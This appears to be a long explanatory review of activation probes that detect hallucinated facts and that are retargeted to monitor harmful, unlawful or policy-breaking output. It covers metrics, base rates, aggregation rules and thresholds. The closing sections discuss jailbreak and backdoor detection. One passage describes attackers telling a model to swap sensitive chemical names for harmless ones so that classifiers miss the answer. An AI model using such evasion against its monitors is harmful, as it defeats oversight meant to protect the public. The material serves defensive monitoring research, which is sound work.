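# Activation probes for detecting unsafe, unlawful or rule-violating output from language models

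## How a probe on internal activations detects factual errors

An activation probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a language model computes internally while processing a text to score the text for some property, called the probe's target. The target may be a false statement, instructions for building a weapon, advice that breaks the law, or an answer that violates a bank's rules for its chatbot. Probes appeal to developers mainly because they require little extra computation. The language model computes its internal numbers anyway, and a simple probe adds one weighted sum, whereas judging the text with a second language model requires a full run of that model.

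Factual errors were an early target for probes and are the easiest to explain, because a date or a name is usually right or wrong and an annotator can look it up. Researchers call fluent but false output a hallucination. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) showed that a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations could separate true statements from false ones.

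### Tokens, layers and activations

Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, numerals and punctuation marks. The model produces its answer one token at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

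The model computes those probabilities from the text through a stack of layers. Each layer receives a vector (a list of numbers) for every token, adds the result of its own computation and passes the vector on. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) lists the dimensions of several open models. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, has seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and 28 layers, and each of its activations consists of 3,584 numbers. A 500-token answer therefore produces 14,000 activations.

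Layers also move information between positions, so a token's vector can include information from all the tokens before it. For example, the activation at the last digit of a year contains some information about the question, the person the sentence is about and the earlier digits. Without this mixing, a classifier that reads only one vector would have little chance of telling whether the year is right.

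### The linear probe and its threshold

The simplest probe is linear. It computes

p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

where h is an activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w · h multiplies each number in the activation by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1: a sum of 2 gives 0.88, a sum of 0 gives 0.5, a sum of −2 gives 0.12. For Qwen2.5-7B the whole probe amounts to 3,585 numbers. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far a given activation lies along it. It can work only if errors and correct statements tend to fall on different sides of a flat boundary.

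Training finds w and b from labelled examples, each of which pairs an activation with a label y that is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct statement. The loss for one example, the binary cross-entropy, is −log p when y is 1 and −log(1 − p) when y is 0, so it is close to zero when p is near y and large when p is near the opposite label. An optimiser adjusts w and b until the average loss stops falling, leaving the language model unchanged.

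A score is not yet a decision. Whoever runs the probe has to choose a threshold, the score above which the probe raises a flag, and every choice trades missed errors against false alarms. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model's answers contain 1,000 names and dates, of which 200 are wrong:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Correct | 80 | 720 | 800 |
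| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

The true-positive rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of errors that the probe flags, here 140 of 200, or 70%. The false-positive rate is the share of correct items that it flags, here 80 of 800, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are errors, here 140 of 220, or 64%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the true-positive rate, here 0.67, and is low if either one is low.

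Precision and F1 depend on the base rate, the share of items that are errors. If only 20 of the 1,000 items were errors, the same probe at the same threshold would flag 14 of them and wrongly flag 98 correct items, so its precision would drop to 12.5%.

Another measure, the AUC, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen error scores higher than a randomly chosen correct statement, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. AUC allows comparisons between detectors whose scores are on different scales. But good ordering raises the AUC even at thresholds nobody would use, such as one that flags half of all correct statements, so careful papers also report the true-positive rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate.

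### A detector for fabricated names, dates and citations

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes the most fully documented design for long texts. Most earlier work had used trivia questions with a single short answer. But users often ask for several paragraphs, which can mix true and false details, and one label for the whole answer is then of little use. Obeso and colleagues wanted a score for every token, available while the model was still writing.

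The researchers first generated text with many errors. They took 2,280 prompts that ask for facts from an existing collection, LongFact, and added an instruction to each to give as many specific names, numbers, places and dates as possible. They also wrote a set about ten times as large, LongFact++, with questions on narrow topics, requests for biographies or references, and questions about famous court cases. The models under study, chiefly Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, gave long answers.

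Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model with access to web search, then annotated each answer. It identified the named entities (people, organisations, places, dates, quantities, citations), searched for evidence and labelled each one "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The instructions required an entity to be correct in its context as well as real, so a real scientist credited with someone else's discovery counted as an error. Obeso and colleagues merged the two negative labels into one class of hallucinated entities. The annotating model sometimes returned a passage that was not in the answer, so the software discarded every span it could not match to the text word for word.

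The annotator labelled entities rather than whole claims because entities are easier to match to tokens. Breaking a paragraph into claims requires rephrasing it, and the rephrased claims no longer line up with particular tokens. An entity has a beginning and an end in the original text, so each token can take the label of the span it belongs to. Half of the labelled spans were no longer than five tokens. However, some errors don't lie in any single entity, such as a false relation between two real people. In such cases the annotator sometimes marked a whole clause.

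The probe reads activations from a layer 95% of the way through the model and gives every token a score. For evaluation, an entity's score is the highest score of any token in its span. Other detection targets need different rules for aggregating token scores.

A difficulty arises in training, because a label covers the whole span while the mistake may occupy a small part of it. In "born in 2002", where the true year is 2001, only the last digits are wrong. A loss that treats every token alike would push the probe to score "born" and "in" as errors, although these words appear in countless correct sentences. Obeso and colleagues therefore combined two terms:

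loss = (1 − ω) · [sum over tokens i of aᵢ · CE(yᵢ, pᵢ)] + ω · [sum over spans s of CE(yₛ, highest pᵢ in s)]

Here CE is the cross-entropy described above. The weight aᵢ is 10 for tokens inside a labelled span and 1 for all others, because ordinary text would otherwise dominate the loss. If the span "born in 2002" is wrong, a good probe might score its four tokens "born", "in", "20" and "02" at 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The per-token term is then 6.3 before weighting, nearly all of it from the low scores on harmless tokens, while the span-maximum term is only 0.1. If the span were correct, the same scores would give a span-maximum term of 2.3, since one high token is enough to raise a false alarm.

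Training gradually raises ω from 0 to 1. The per-token term gives a steady signal from every position early on, and the maximum later lets the probe concentrate on the token where the error shows. The schedule came from a 2025 paper by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues on classifiers that block attempts to extract harmful content, an early sign that the design can be used to detect more than factual errors.

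Averaging over tokens would lose much of this signal. Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, analysed a close relative of the span maximum that takes the maximum of each learned feature over all tokens. They assumed that only s of the T tokens in a hallucinated answer carry any evidence. Under this assumption, the squared size of the training signal with a maximum, relative to that with an average, grows at least in proportion to (T/s)². The assumption is strict because it sets the contribution of all other tokens to exactly zero, but a maximum would plausibly still give a stronger training signal than an average for a two-token error in a long answer.

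### Results and their limits

Obeso and colleagues compared the linear probe with a stronger variant and with measures of uncertainty. The variant adds low-rank adapters, small trainable matrices inserted into the layers below the probe, so that training can reshape the activations themselves. Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Semantic entropy samples ten continuations, groups those that mean the same and measures the spread over the groups, which makes it much more expensive. AUC for Llama-3.3-70B came out as follows:

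| Test set | Linear probe | Probe with adapters | Token entropy | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers, not in training) | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| MATH (worked solutions, not in training) | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.79 |

Asking the two Llama models directly whether one of their sentences contained a hallucination worked acceptably on short answers (AUC 0.81 to 0.89) but poorly on long ones (0.58 to 0.68). The probe's results on MATH are more surprising, because a probe trained on names and dates has no obvious reason to detect wrong calculations. These results suggest that the probe learned a more general signal of correctness, although error probes have also failed on datasets unlike their training data.

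At a false-positive rate of 10%, the linear probe found 65% of the hallucinated entities in LongFact, and the version with adapters found 72%. Obeso and colleagues judged this too unreliable for production. In one experiment, they had Llama-3.3-70B answer short factual questions and stopped it with "I don't know" whenever a token scored above 0.5. Accuracy on the questions it still answered rose from 28% to 50%, but the share of questions it answered fell from 76% to 19%, so correct answers fell from about 21% of all questions to under 10%.

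The adapters also change the text the model writes. On Llama-3.1-8B, adapters trained without a constraint on this change lowered the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 70.9% to 63.4%. Adding a penalty for departing from the original model's token probabilities brought the score back to 71.2% and lowered AUC only slightly, from 0.894 to 0.890. A plain linear probe doesn't change the model, so it doesn't need this penalty.

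The evaluation scores spans that the annotator has already marked, but nobody marks entities during a live conversation. The pipeline in *Features as Rewards* (2026) addresses this with two probes. One predicts whether neighbouring tokens belong to the same entity, and the other evaluates the entity once its boundaries are known.

Labelling by web search is expensive, so it is useful to know whether probes trained on one kind of text work on another. On Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained only on short trivia answers, which are cheaper to label, scored about 0.10 AUC lower on long text than probes trained on long text, however many short examples they were trained on. Probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 AUC below trivia-trained probes on trivia. This is presumably because long answers surround each error with a lot of correct text, which probes trained only on short answers haven't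 learned to ignore.

Labelled text transfers better between models than between formats. A probe on Mistral-Small-24B performed about equally well, within 0.02 AUC, whether its training text came from Mistral itself or from Llama-3.1-8B. The probed model doesn't need to have written the text, because it can process someone else's labelled answer and produce activations for it. A probe can also score answers written by a different model, though this requires the extra step of running the text through the probed model, and AUC typically dropped by 0.02 to 0.04.

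In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, Liang and Wang (2025) trained probes on Qwen2.5-7B using annotations that Obeso and colleagues had released. On LongFact, they report an AUC of 0.90 for a linear probe and 0.95 for a small neural network. The neural network's advantage needs confirmation because their table gives each probe an accuracy identical to its AUC to four decimal places, which is unlikely for two different measures.

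### How good the labels are

A probe learns to reproduce its labels, including any mistakes in them. Obeso and colleagues checked their labels in several ways. In one check, a human annotator looked up 50 randomly chosen entities without seeing the automatic labels and agreed with them in 84% of cases. With a sample this small, the true rate of agreement could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

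The researchers tested the annotation pipeline on 100 Wikipedia passages that a model had rephrased and into which it had inserted 904 specific errors. The pipeline found 729 of the errors (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. It correctly labelled every span it selected that contained an inserted error, so it missed only errors that it never selected for checking. Labelled spans get ten times the weight of background tokens, so an error left among the background tokens has less effect. Wikipedia is easy to search, so the pipeline probably does worse on real fabrications about obscure subjects.

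The noise affects the test data as well as the training data, which limits how high any measured score can be. Relabelling 224 answers with the larger Claude Opus 4 raised AUC by only about 0.01, so the results do not depend on one annotator, but both annotators come from the same company and may make the same mistakes. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) has a critic model examine every output several times to reduce the variance of a single critique, but repetition does not correct mistakes that the critic makes every time.

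### The model's own uncertainty as a rival signal

Token probabilities are a simpler source of information about errors. When a model has learned a firm association between a question and an answer, it puts most of the probability on that answer. Without that association, the probability tends to spread over several plausible candidates, and whichever one the model outputs has a low probability. Output confidence, the probability of the chosen tokens adjusted for length, therefore tracks factual error without a probe, labels or access to activations.

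Roy and colleagues tested whether a probe adds anything to output confidence. They put 500 TriviaQA questions to seven models of between 117 million and 7 billion parameters and trained linear probes on activations from just before the answer and from its first few tokens. Output confidence had a higher AUC than the probe in all five models of 410 million parameters or more, including Qwen2.5-7B (0.75 against 0.67) and Pythia-6.9B (0.76 against 0.66). (The paper's text gives the gaps for these two models as 0.087 and 0.157, but its results table gives 0.081 and 0.101.) They also added the probe's direction to the activations during generation, at several strengths, but this corrected none of the wrong answers. A direction that helps detect errors therefore does not necessarily control them.

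The test put the probes at a disadvantage. Five hundred questions are few when each activation holds thousands of numbers, and Obeso and colleagues trained on about 25,000 labelled answers. The probes also used no activations beyond the start of the answer. However, Obeso and colleagues made their short-answer test easier than ordinary trivia by keeping only questions that the model got right five times out of five or wrong five times out of five. Even so, token entropy scored 0.94 on Llama-3.1-8B, higher than the linear probe's 0.92. Only the probe with adapters scored higher, at 0.97.

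Other comparisons are just as mixed. Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, averaged results over three question-answering tasks. Linear probes on the last layer scored 6.6 to 8.7 points of AUC higher than entropy in four models, from Alpaca-7B (85.2 against 78.6) to Llama-7B (77.7 against 69.0), but lower in Llama-3.1-8B (66.1 against 69.7). Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets and found almost the same average for methods based on probabilities as for those based on internal states, 64.6 against 65.0 on Qwen3-8B. The internal-state average, however, combines trained probes with methods that use no labels and often do badly. On question answering with the same model, the Azaria and Mitchell classifier scored 80.9, against 66.6 for perplexity, a measure that rises as the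 probability of the chosen tokens falls. Its lead was smaller on Llama-3.1-8B, 81.0 against 76.0.

The rival signal does not fade in a somewhat larger model either. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Gemma 3 27B, the probability of the answer predicted its correctness with an AUC of 0.76, and the model's stated confidence did so with an AUC of 0.74. A probe on the token just after the answer reached 0.986, but it predicted the model's own later verdict on the answer, and the model endorsed 68% of its wrong answers when asked to check them. The 0.986 figure therefore does not measure how well a probe would find errors.

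The evidence for probes over entropy is strongest on long answers. After a phrase such as "she later published", many different continuations would be true, so a wide spread of probability doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks the fact. This probably explains why both kinds of entropy fell to about 0.71 on LongFact while the probes still performed well. But the gap may be overstated, because the probe was trained on labels from the same pipeline that marked the test answers. If that pipeline tends to reject correct but obscure entities, a trained probe can learn to do the same and score higher as a result, whereas an untrained entropy score cannot. TriviaQA avoids this problem because its labels come from reference answers. On that dataset, the linear probe had a clear advantage on the 70-billion-parameter model but none on the smaller one.

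A fairer comparison would fit the uncertainty measure to the same labels as the probe and test both on the same items. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) recommends this as the default, after comparing the two on a different task, detecting answers that are sensitive to misleading shortcuts in physics problems. A fitted entropy score reached an AUC of 0.727, and the probe's AUC was 0.033 higher, with a 95% interval for the difference from −0.074 to +0.141.

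A probe's only advantage that output confidence cannot match is timing. It can score the activation at the end of the question, early enough to trigger a search or a refusal, while output confidence is available only after the model has produced tokens. The early scores in Roy and colleagues were weak, with AUCs between 0.60 and 0.66 in the four largest models, which might justify a search but hardly a refusal.

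## What has to change when the target is a violation instead of an error

The arithmetic of an error detector isn't specific to facts, so the same method can be trained to detect violations by changing the labels. If instructions on building a weapon are labelled 1 and everything else is labelled 0, the optimiser finds weights that separate the two. The harder decisions are what counts as a violation, how much text each label covers, how to combine the token scores and how many false alarms the operator can tolerate.

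### Three meanings of "the same probe"

When people say the same probe works on another target, they usually mean the same design. In this process, called retargeting, developers keep the form of the classifier and the training procedure but train new weights on labels for the new target. A retargeted linear probe for Qwen2.5-7B still consists of 3,585 numbers, but all of them may have new values. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, treat collecting labels and retraining the probe as routine work, required whenever a new area of harm needs monitoring. They used two designs on six targets, including false statements, harmful requests and breaches of a content policy.

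There is a logical reason to doubt that weights trained on errors also detect violations. Instructions for making a weapon are most dangerous when they are correct, and a good error detector should give correct text a low score. Weights often fail to transfer even from one kind of truth to another. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained a separate linear probe for each of several tasks and found that probes transferred only between tasks whose weight vectors pointed in similar directions. Most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5 (an angle of more than 60 degrees).

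A probe can do worse than chance on a kind of data it wasn't trained on. In tests on Llama-3.3-70B, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found AUCs above 0.95 when probes were tested on the same kind of data they were trained on. But a probe trained on one unusual form of lying had an AUC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, which means it ranked about 72% of true-false pairs the wrong way round. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each of them, so the activations did contain a shared signal that training on a single kind had missed.

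The phrase can also describe one probe with several outputs. Each output k has its own weights and constant and computes sigmoid(wₖ · h + bₖ) from the same activation h. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) trained 55 linear probes this way, one for each subcategory of harm, though with only ten harmful prompts per subcategory. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) proposes deploying probes that give a separate risk score for each policy, although the classifier it describes only separates harmful from benign prompts. Extra outputs add little computation, since 55 of them on activations of 3,584 numbers need about 197,000 parameters. But each output needs its own labels and threshold, so adding one takes the same work as retargeting.

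Retargeting affects the parts of the detector as follows:

| | Factual error | Harmful content | Breach of a rule or law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of the label | The world | A written definition of harm | A rule and the circumstances of the case |
| Unit | An entity or a claim | Usually a whole exchange | An exchange, sometimes with facts from outside it |
| Aggregation | Maximum over a short span | Rolling window or attention over a long text | Depends on whether the rule bans a phrase or a kind of advice |
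| Typical response | Warning, search or abstention | Block, or a check by a stronger classifier | Correction, block or human review |

### What the label refers to

A date's correct value is the same for every user and company, even when searches fail or sources conflict, and annotators don't need a theory of what makes a date wrong.

Harmful content has no such reference. An annotator can only compare the text with a written definition, and the difficult cases lie near its boundary. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) studied requests to Google's Gemini model for help with cyberattacks. The data include hard negatives, which are acceptable cases that closely resemble violations, such as a request to explain how the attackers in the 2017 Equifax breach got in. Security experts had to label these cases, because a web search can confirm how the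 breach happened but not whether explaining it is a violation.

Some datasets leave out borderline cases. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated each conversation from 1 to 10, and the researchers discarded those rated 4 to 7. This makes the labels more reliable, but it also makes the test easier than real traffic, which includes borderline conversations.

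The text alone may not determine whether a rule has been broken. Wu and Wei's policy dataset pairs each piece of content with one policy clause that it violates and one that it doesn't. A probe applied to the content alone would give both versions the same score. The model must therefore process the clause together with the content, or the developer must fix one set of rules and train the probe on labels that apply it. With fixed rules, the monitored text can be shorter, but the labels go out of date when the organisation changes a rule. Legal labels also depend on other facts, such as the jurisdiction.

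The targets also overlap. Suppose an online shop's chatbot tells a customer that a heater is certified for bathrooms when it isn't. The statement is a factual error. It also breaches company policy if the policy forbids safety claims that aren't on the product sheet, and it may be unlawful under rules against misleading customers. Datasets of harmful text contain similar combinations. *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, includes an item labelled as illegal activity, fraud and a privacy violation at once. A detector for several targets therefore needs a separate yes-or-no score for each one, because choosing a single category would drop the other labels that apply.

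In other cases the error label and the violation label differ. If the heater is certified but the product sheet doesn't mention it, the chatbot's statement is true and still breaches the policy. Giving the wrong founding date for the shop is an error but probably doesn't breach the policy. Training and test data need both kinds of case. If every breach in the data is also false, a probe can score well by detecting errors and will miss true statements that the policy forbids.

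*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) uses a sycophancy dataset with this kind of control. The paper defines sycophancy as agreeing with a user's false claim, and in 29% of the negative examples the model agrees with a user who is right. A probe that had learned to detect agreement instead of sycophancy would wrongly flag these examples.

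### From a span to an exchange

Many violations, unlike a fabricated name, have no clear location in the text. The same list of household chemicals is harmless in an answer about cleaning but may be harmful in one about poison gas. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes attackers who told a model to replace the names of sensitive chemicals with harmless ones, so that the answer made little sense without the request. The paper's system therefore assigns a single label to the user's input and the model's response together.

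A probe can still score every token of the response. The model's layers move information from the request into the activations of the response, so the same chemical name has different activations in the two answers. But the label now covers thousands of tokens, including introductions and safety advice that are harmless by themselves, so training on exchange-level labels needs special loss functions.

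The probe's designer also has to choose which tokens it uses, and Bajwa and Poesio's choice depended on the target. For deception and sycophancy, they used only the model's response. In the deception data, the model was instructed beforehand to be honest or deceptive, so including those instructions would have given the label away. For high-stakes conversations, they used the words of every speaker, since any of them can raise the stakes. They removed the markers that separate speakers, which made up 53% of the tokens in a training example and diluted the signal.

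The unit also determines how to count false alarms. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, considers a monitor with several opportunities to raise an alarm during one task. If there are ten independent opportunities, each with a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in an acceptable task is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the opportunities aren't independent, that chance can be anywhere from 5% to 50%. An operator therefore can't tell from a per-token or per-step rate alone how many users false alarms will interrupt.

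### Four ways to combine token scores

When one label covers many tokens, the aggregation rule largely determines which pattern of scores raises a flag. Four rules are common:

- Mean aggregation averages all token scores.
- Maximum aggregation takes the highest one.
- Rolling-window aggregation averages every run of M consecutive tokens and takes the highest of these averages.
- Attention-weighted aggregation computes a weighted average, in which token t has the weight aₜ = exp(q · hₜ) / Σⱼ exp(q · hⱼ). The vector q is a second set of weights that the probe learns, and the division makes the aₜ add up to 1.

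In an invented example, eight tokens score 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1. The second token is the name of a dangerous pathogen, and the fifth to seventh are part of an instruction for growing it. The rolling window covers three tokens, and the attention weights are 0.02, 0.10, 0.03, 0.05, 0.25, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.05. The last column shows an acceptable text in which the pathogen's name scores the same but the instruction is missing, so tokens five to seven score 0.1. For simplicity, the attention weights stay the same for this text, although a real probe would compute new ones.

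| Rule | Calculation for the original text | Original text | Name only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.2 / 8 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Maximum | highest of the eight scores | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Rolling window | (0.6 + 0.7 + 0.6) / 3 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Attention-weighted | sum of weight × score | 0.59 | 0.18 |

At a threshold of 0.5, taking the maximum score flags both texts, and taking the mean flags neither. The rolling window and the attention weights flag only the text with the instruction. For an error detector, the maximum might have been the right choice, because the second token could be the last digits of a wrong year.

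Length also changes the results. If another 72 harmless tokens with a score of 0.1 follow the original text, the mean drops to 0.13, while the maximum and the rolling window stay the same. The attention-weighted score drops too, unless the new tokens receive almost no weight. If each new token had the same weight before the division as the eighth token, the score would be 0.21. Kramár and colleagues designed probes that use a maximum to prevent this dilution when a short harmful request is part of a very long input. But a maximum over more tokens is also more likely to include a misleadingly high score.

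These differences also matter for probes that run while the model is writing. A maximum cannot fall as the text grows, so a flag raised early still holds at the end, whereas a mean can cross the threshold and later drop back below it.

The best aggregation rule depends on how the evidence is distributed across the text. For high-stakes conversations, McKenzie and colleagues found that attention-weighted and mean aggregation worked better than taking the maximum on most datasets, probably because the stakes depend on the whole context. The maximum did nearly as well on one set of medical dialogues, perhaps because specific words indicated the stakes.

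*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) argues that detectors of weapons-related content raise false alarms on expert text because a few technical terms dominate the score. Its method averages the scores of the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows, which is meant to require support from several windows before text is flagged. But the windows overlap, and a single token lies in up to 16 of them, so one extreme score can raise all eight. Much of the protection against an isolated technical term must therefore come from averaging within each window and from a training penalty on uneven scores in harmless exchanges.

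### What happens after a flag

The right threshold depends on what a flag triggers. If the software only highlights a doubtful name, a false alarm wastes a few seconds of the reader's time. False alarms do more harm when the system abstains. In the experiment by Obeso and colleagues, stopping doubtful answers removed about half of the correct ones. A misuse monitor that blocks text during generation also withholds everything the model would have written afterwards, and the user may have no way to appeal.

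Review is an intermediate response between a warning and a block. The system passes the exchange to a person or to a classifier that uses more compute, and the exchange can usually continue if the reviewer finds it acceptable. McKenzie and colleagues considered their best probe unsuitable for acting directly on users, because it found only 43% of high-stakes cases at a false-positive rate of 1%. They still recommended it as an initial filter, where false-positive rates of 20% to 40% can be acceptable if the next classifier is accurate. An operator can also set two thresholds on one probe, a low one for review and a high one for blocking.

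A probe's threshold has to be set again for each new target, even when the design stays the same. It may not even carry over to new data for the same target, as *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found for harmful requests. Setting a threshold for a very low false-positive rate also takes many examples. Gao calculates that showing with 95% confidence that a threshold keeps false positives below 5% takes at least 59 independent acceptable cases, none of which exceeds the threshold. This is the smallest m for which 0.95ᵐ is at most 0.05. For a limit of 0.05%, the same calculation gives about 6,000 cases.

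### Rare violations and the limits of AUC

The largest difference between error detection and misuse monitoring is often the base rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) gives the formula for precision at a base rate π, which in the terms used here is

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. The following illustrative cases all have a true-positive rate of 90%:

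| Illustrative case | Errors or violations | Acceptable cases | FPR | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 entities in answers | 200 | 800 | 5% | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| 1,000,000 exchanges | 100 | 999,900 | 5% | 90 | 49,995 | 0.18% |
| 1,000,000 exchanges | 100 | 999,900 | 0.05% | 90 | 500 | 15% |

With identical rates, about four in five flags are correct for the entities, but fewer than one in five hundred are correct for the exchanges. At two minutes per flag, a reviewer would need about 1,670 hours for the second case and about 20 for the third. The third case requires a better probe, because raising the threshold on the same probe would usually also lower the true-positive rate. To match the entity detector's 82% precision, the monitor could wrongly flag only 20 of the million exchanges, a false-positive rate of 0.002%.

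Error detectors have the same problem when errors are rare. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested tools that look for fabricated citations in research papers. At a base rate of 2%, only 4% of the entries that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 flagged were fabricated. The problem is easy to overlook in studies of hallucination because long answers from a model that makes many mistakes have a much higher base rate of errors.

The base rate also affects how developers should weigh the two kinds of mistake. Kramár and colleagues choose a threshold by minimising a weighted average of error rates, in which false alarms on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50 and missed attacks a weight of 5. Because these weights apply to rates, the relative weight of a single mistake depends on the traffic. In the illustrative million exchanges, one percentage point of the false-positive rate is about 10,000 exchanges, while one percentage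 point of the miss rate is a single exchange. One missed attack therefore counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms, even though the weight on the false-alarm rate is ten times larger.

The kind of acceptable cases in a test matters as well as their number. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports one detector's precision at a 2% attack rate. Precision was 11.7% when all the acceptable cases were ordinary, 7.6% when 27% of them were hard negatives (acceptable cases that resemble attacks), and 3.9% when all of them were. A monitor tested only against casual conversation will therefore look better than it would on a platform for security researchers.

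AUC reflects none of this, because it doesn't depend on the base rate or on a threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate, and false-positive rates below 0.05% take up only 1/2,000 of the horizontal axis. A probe that found no violations in this range and all of them beyond it would have an AUC of 0.9995, but it would be useless to an operator who can't accept more than 0.05% false alarms. Less extreme gaps occur in practice. One of Gao's monitors had an AUC of 0.957 but found only 64% of high-stakes inputs at a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 5%. That threshold was stricter than necessary, since the measured false-positive rate was 0.7%.

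AUC is more informative for error detectors because their usable thresholds cover more of the curve. A false-positive rate of up to 10% may be tolerable for a warning, and that range covers a tenth of the curve's horizontal axis. In Obeso and colleagues' LongFact test on Llama-3.3-70B, the methods ranked in the same order by AUC as by the share of errors detected at a 10% false-positive rate. The rankings differed on MATH, where the probe with adapters had the higher AUC but the plain linear probe detected more errors at that rate, 69% against 65%.

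Bajwa and Poesio defend AUC for monitoring too, arguing that the ranking of cases matters most and that their different probes have no common threshold. This is a good reason to use AUC to compare designs during development, but a weaker one for judging a deployed monitor, even if reviewers just read the highest-scoring exchanges each day. They might read 500 out of a million, and the order of the other 999,500 affects the AUC but not what they find.

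## Experiments that run one design on several targets

The most direct test of retargeting is to train one design on several targets and compare the results. In studies that do this, a design built for one target usually works on others. These studies are weaker evidence about which targets are easier to detect, because each target has its own dataset.

### Truth, ethics and news topics

Kramár and colleagues mainly studied requests for help with cyberattacks, but in an appendix they applied the same probe designs to public datasets on truthfulness, ethics and news. They used the base version of Gemma-2 9B, an open Google model, which was not trained as an assistant. The datasets come from the 113 yes-or-no classification tasks that Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected to compare probing methods in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* The training and test examples come from the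 same distribution, so the scores are weak evidence of how the probes would perform on new kinds of text.

The most successful simple design was an attention probe with ten heads. A small neural network first transforms each activation. Each head then computes its own attention-weighted average of token scores, and the probe adds up the ten averages. The appendix also includes two linear designs. One is Kantamneni and colleagues' logistic regression, which uses only the last token, and the other averages its scores over all tokens. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their own designs 100 times per dataset from different random starting weights. The median AUCs were:

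| Dataset | Attention probe | Logistic regression, last token | Linear probe, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Commonsense Morality | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Deontology | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Justice | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Virtue Ethics | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| News about technology | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| News about politics | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| News about entertainment | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

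(The appendix's text mentions 12 datasets and an overall median of 0.975 for the attention probe. Its table covers nine datasets, including an easy one on text length, and gives 0.983.)

The ranking of the targets depends on the probe. With logistic regression, truthfulness looks much easier to detect than commonsense morality, but with the attention probe the two are equal. Testing only one of these designs could therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about the targets.

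The two linear designs differ even more. Kramár and colleagues attribute this to training settings they had tuned for much larger probes. But those settings worked well on news, where the averaging probe matched or beat logistic regression on two of the three topics. Averaging may be part of the reason. Words that indicate a topic occur throughout an article, but a moral judgement often depends on how the parts of a sentence fit together. The last token's activation can reflect that better than an average of separate token scores.

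The choice of aggregation at test time also affected the targets differently. Kramár and colleagues trained one 20-head probe with a rolling window but switched to each head's highest token score for testing. The AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.87 on Commonsense Morality but stayed at 0.98 on political news. Random starting weights mattered less. On average, the best of the 100 runs had an AUC only about 0.01 above the median.

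However, the ethics datasets are a poor substitute for misuse data because their labels are moral judgements about short descriptions, and a sentence describing a theft is not itself harmful output. The appendix shows that one design can learn very different labels, but it doesn't compare error detection with misuse monitoring.

### Jailbreaks, false answers and backdoors

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide a closer comparison in *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer*. They trained their detector, AbnorDetector, separately for three targets: jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), hallucinated answers, and backdoors (hidden behaviours, set off by a trigger phrase, that an attacker trains into a model).

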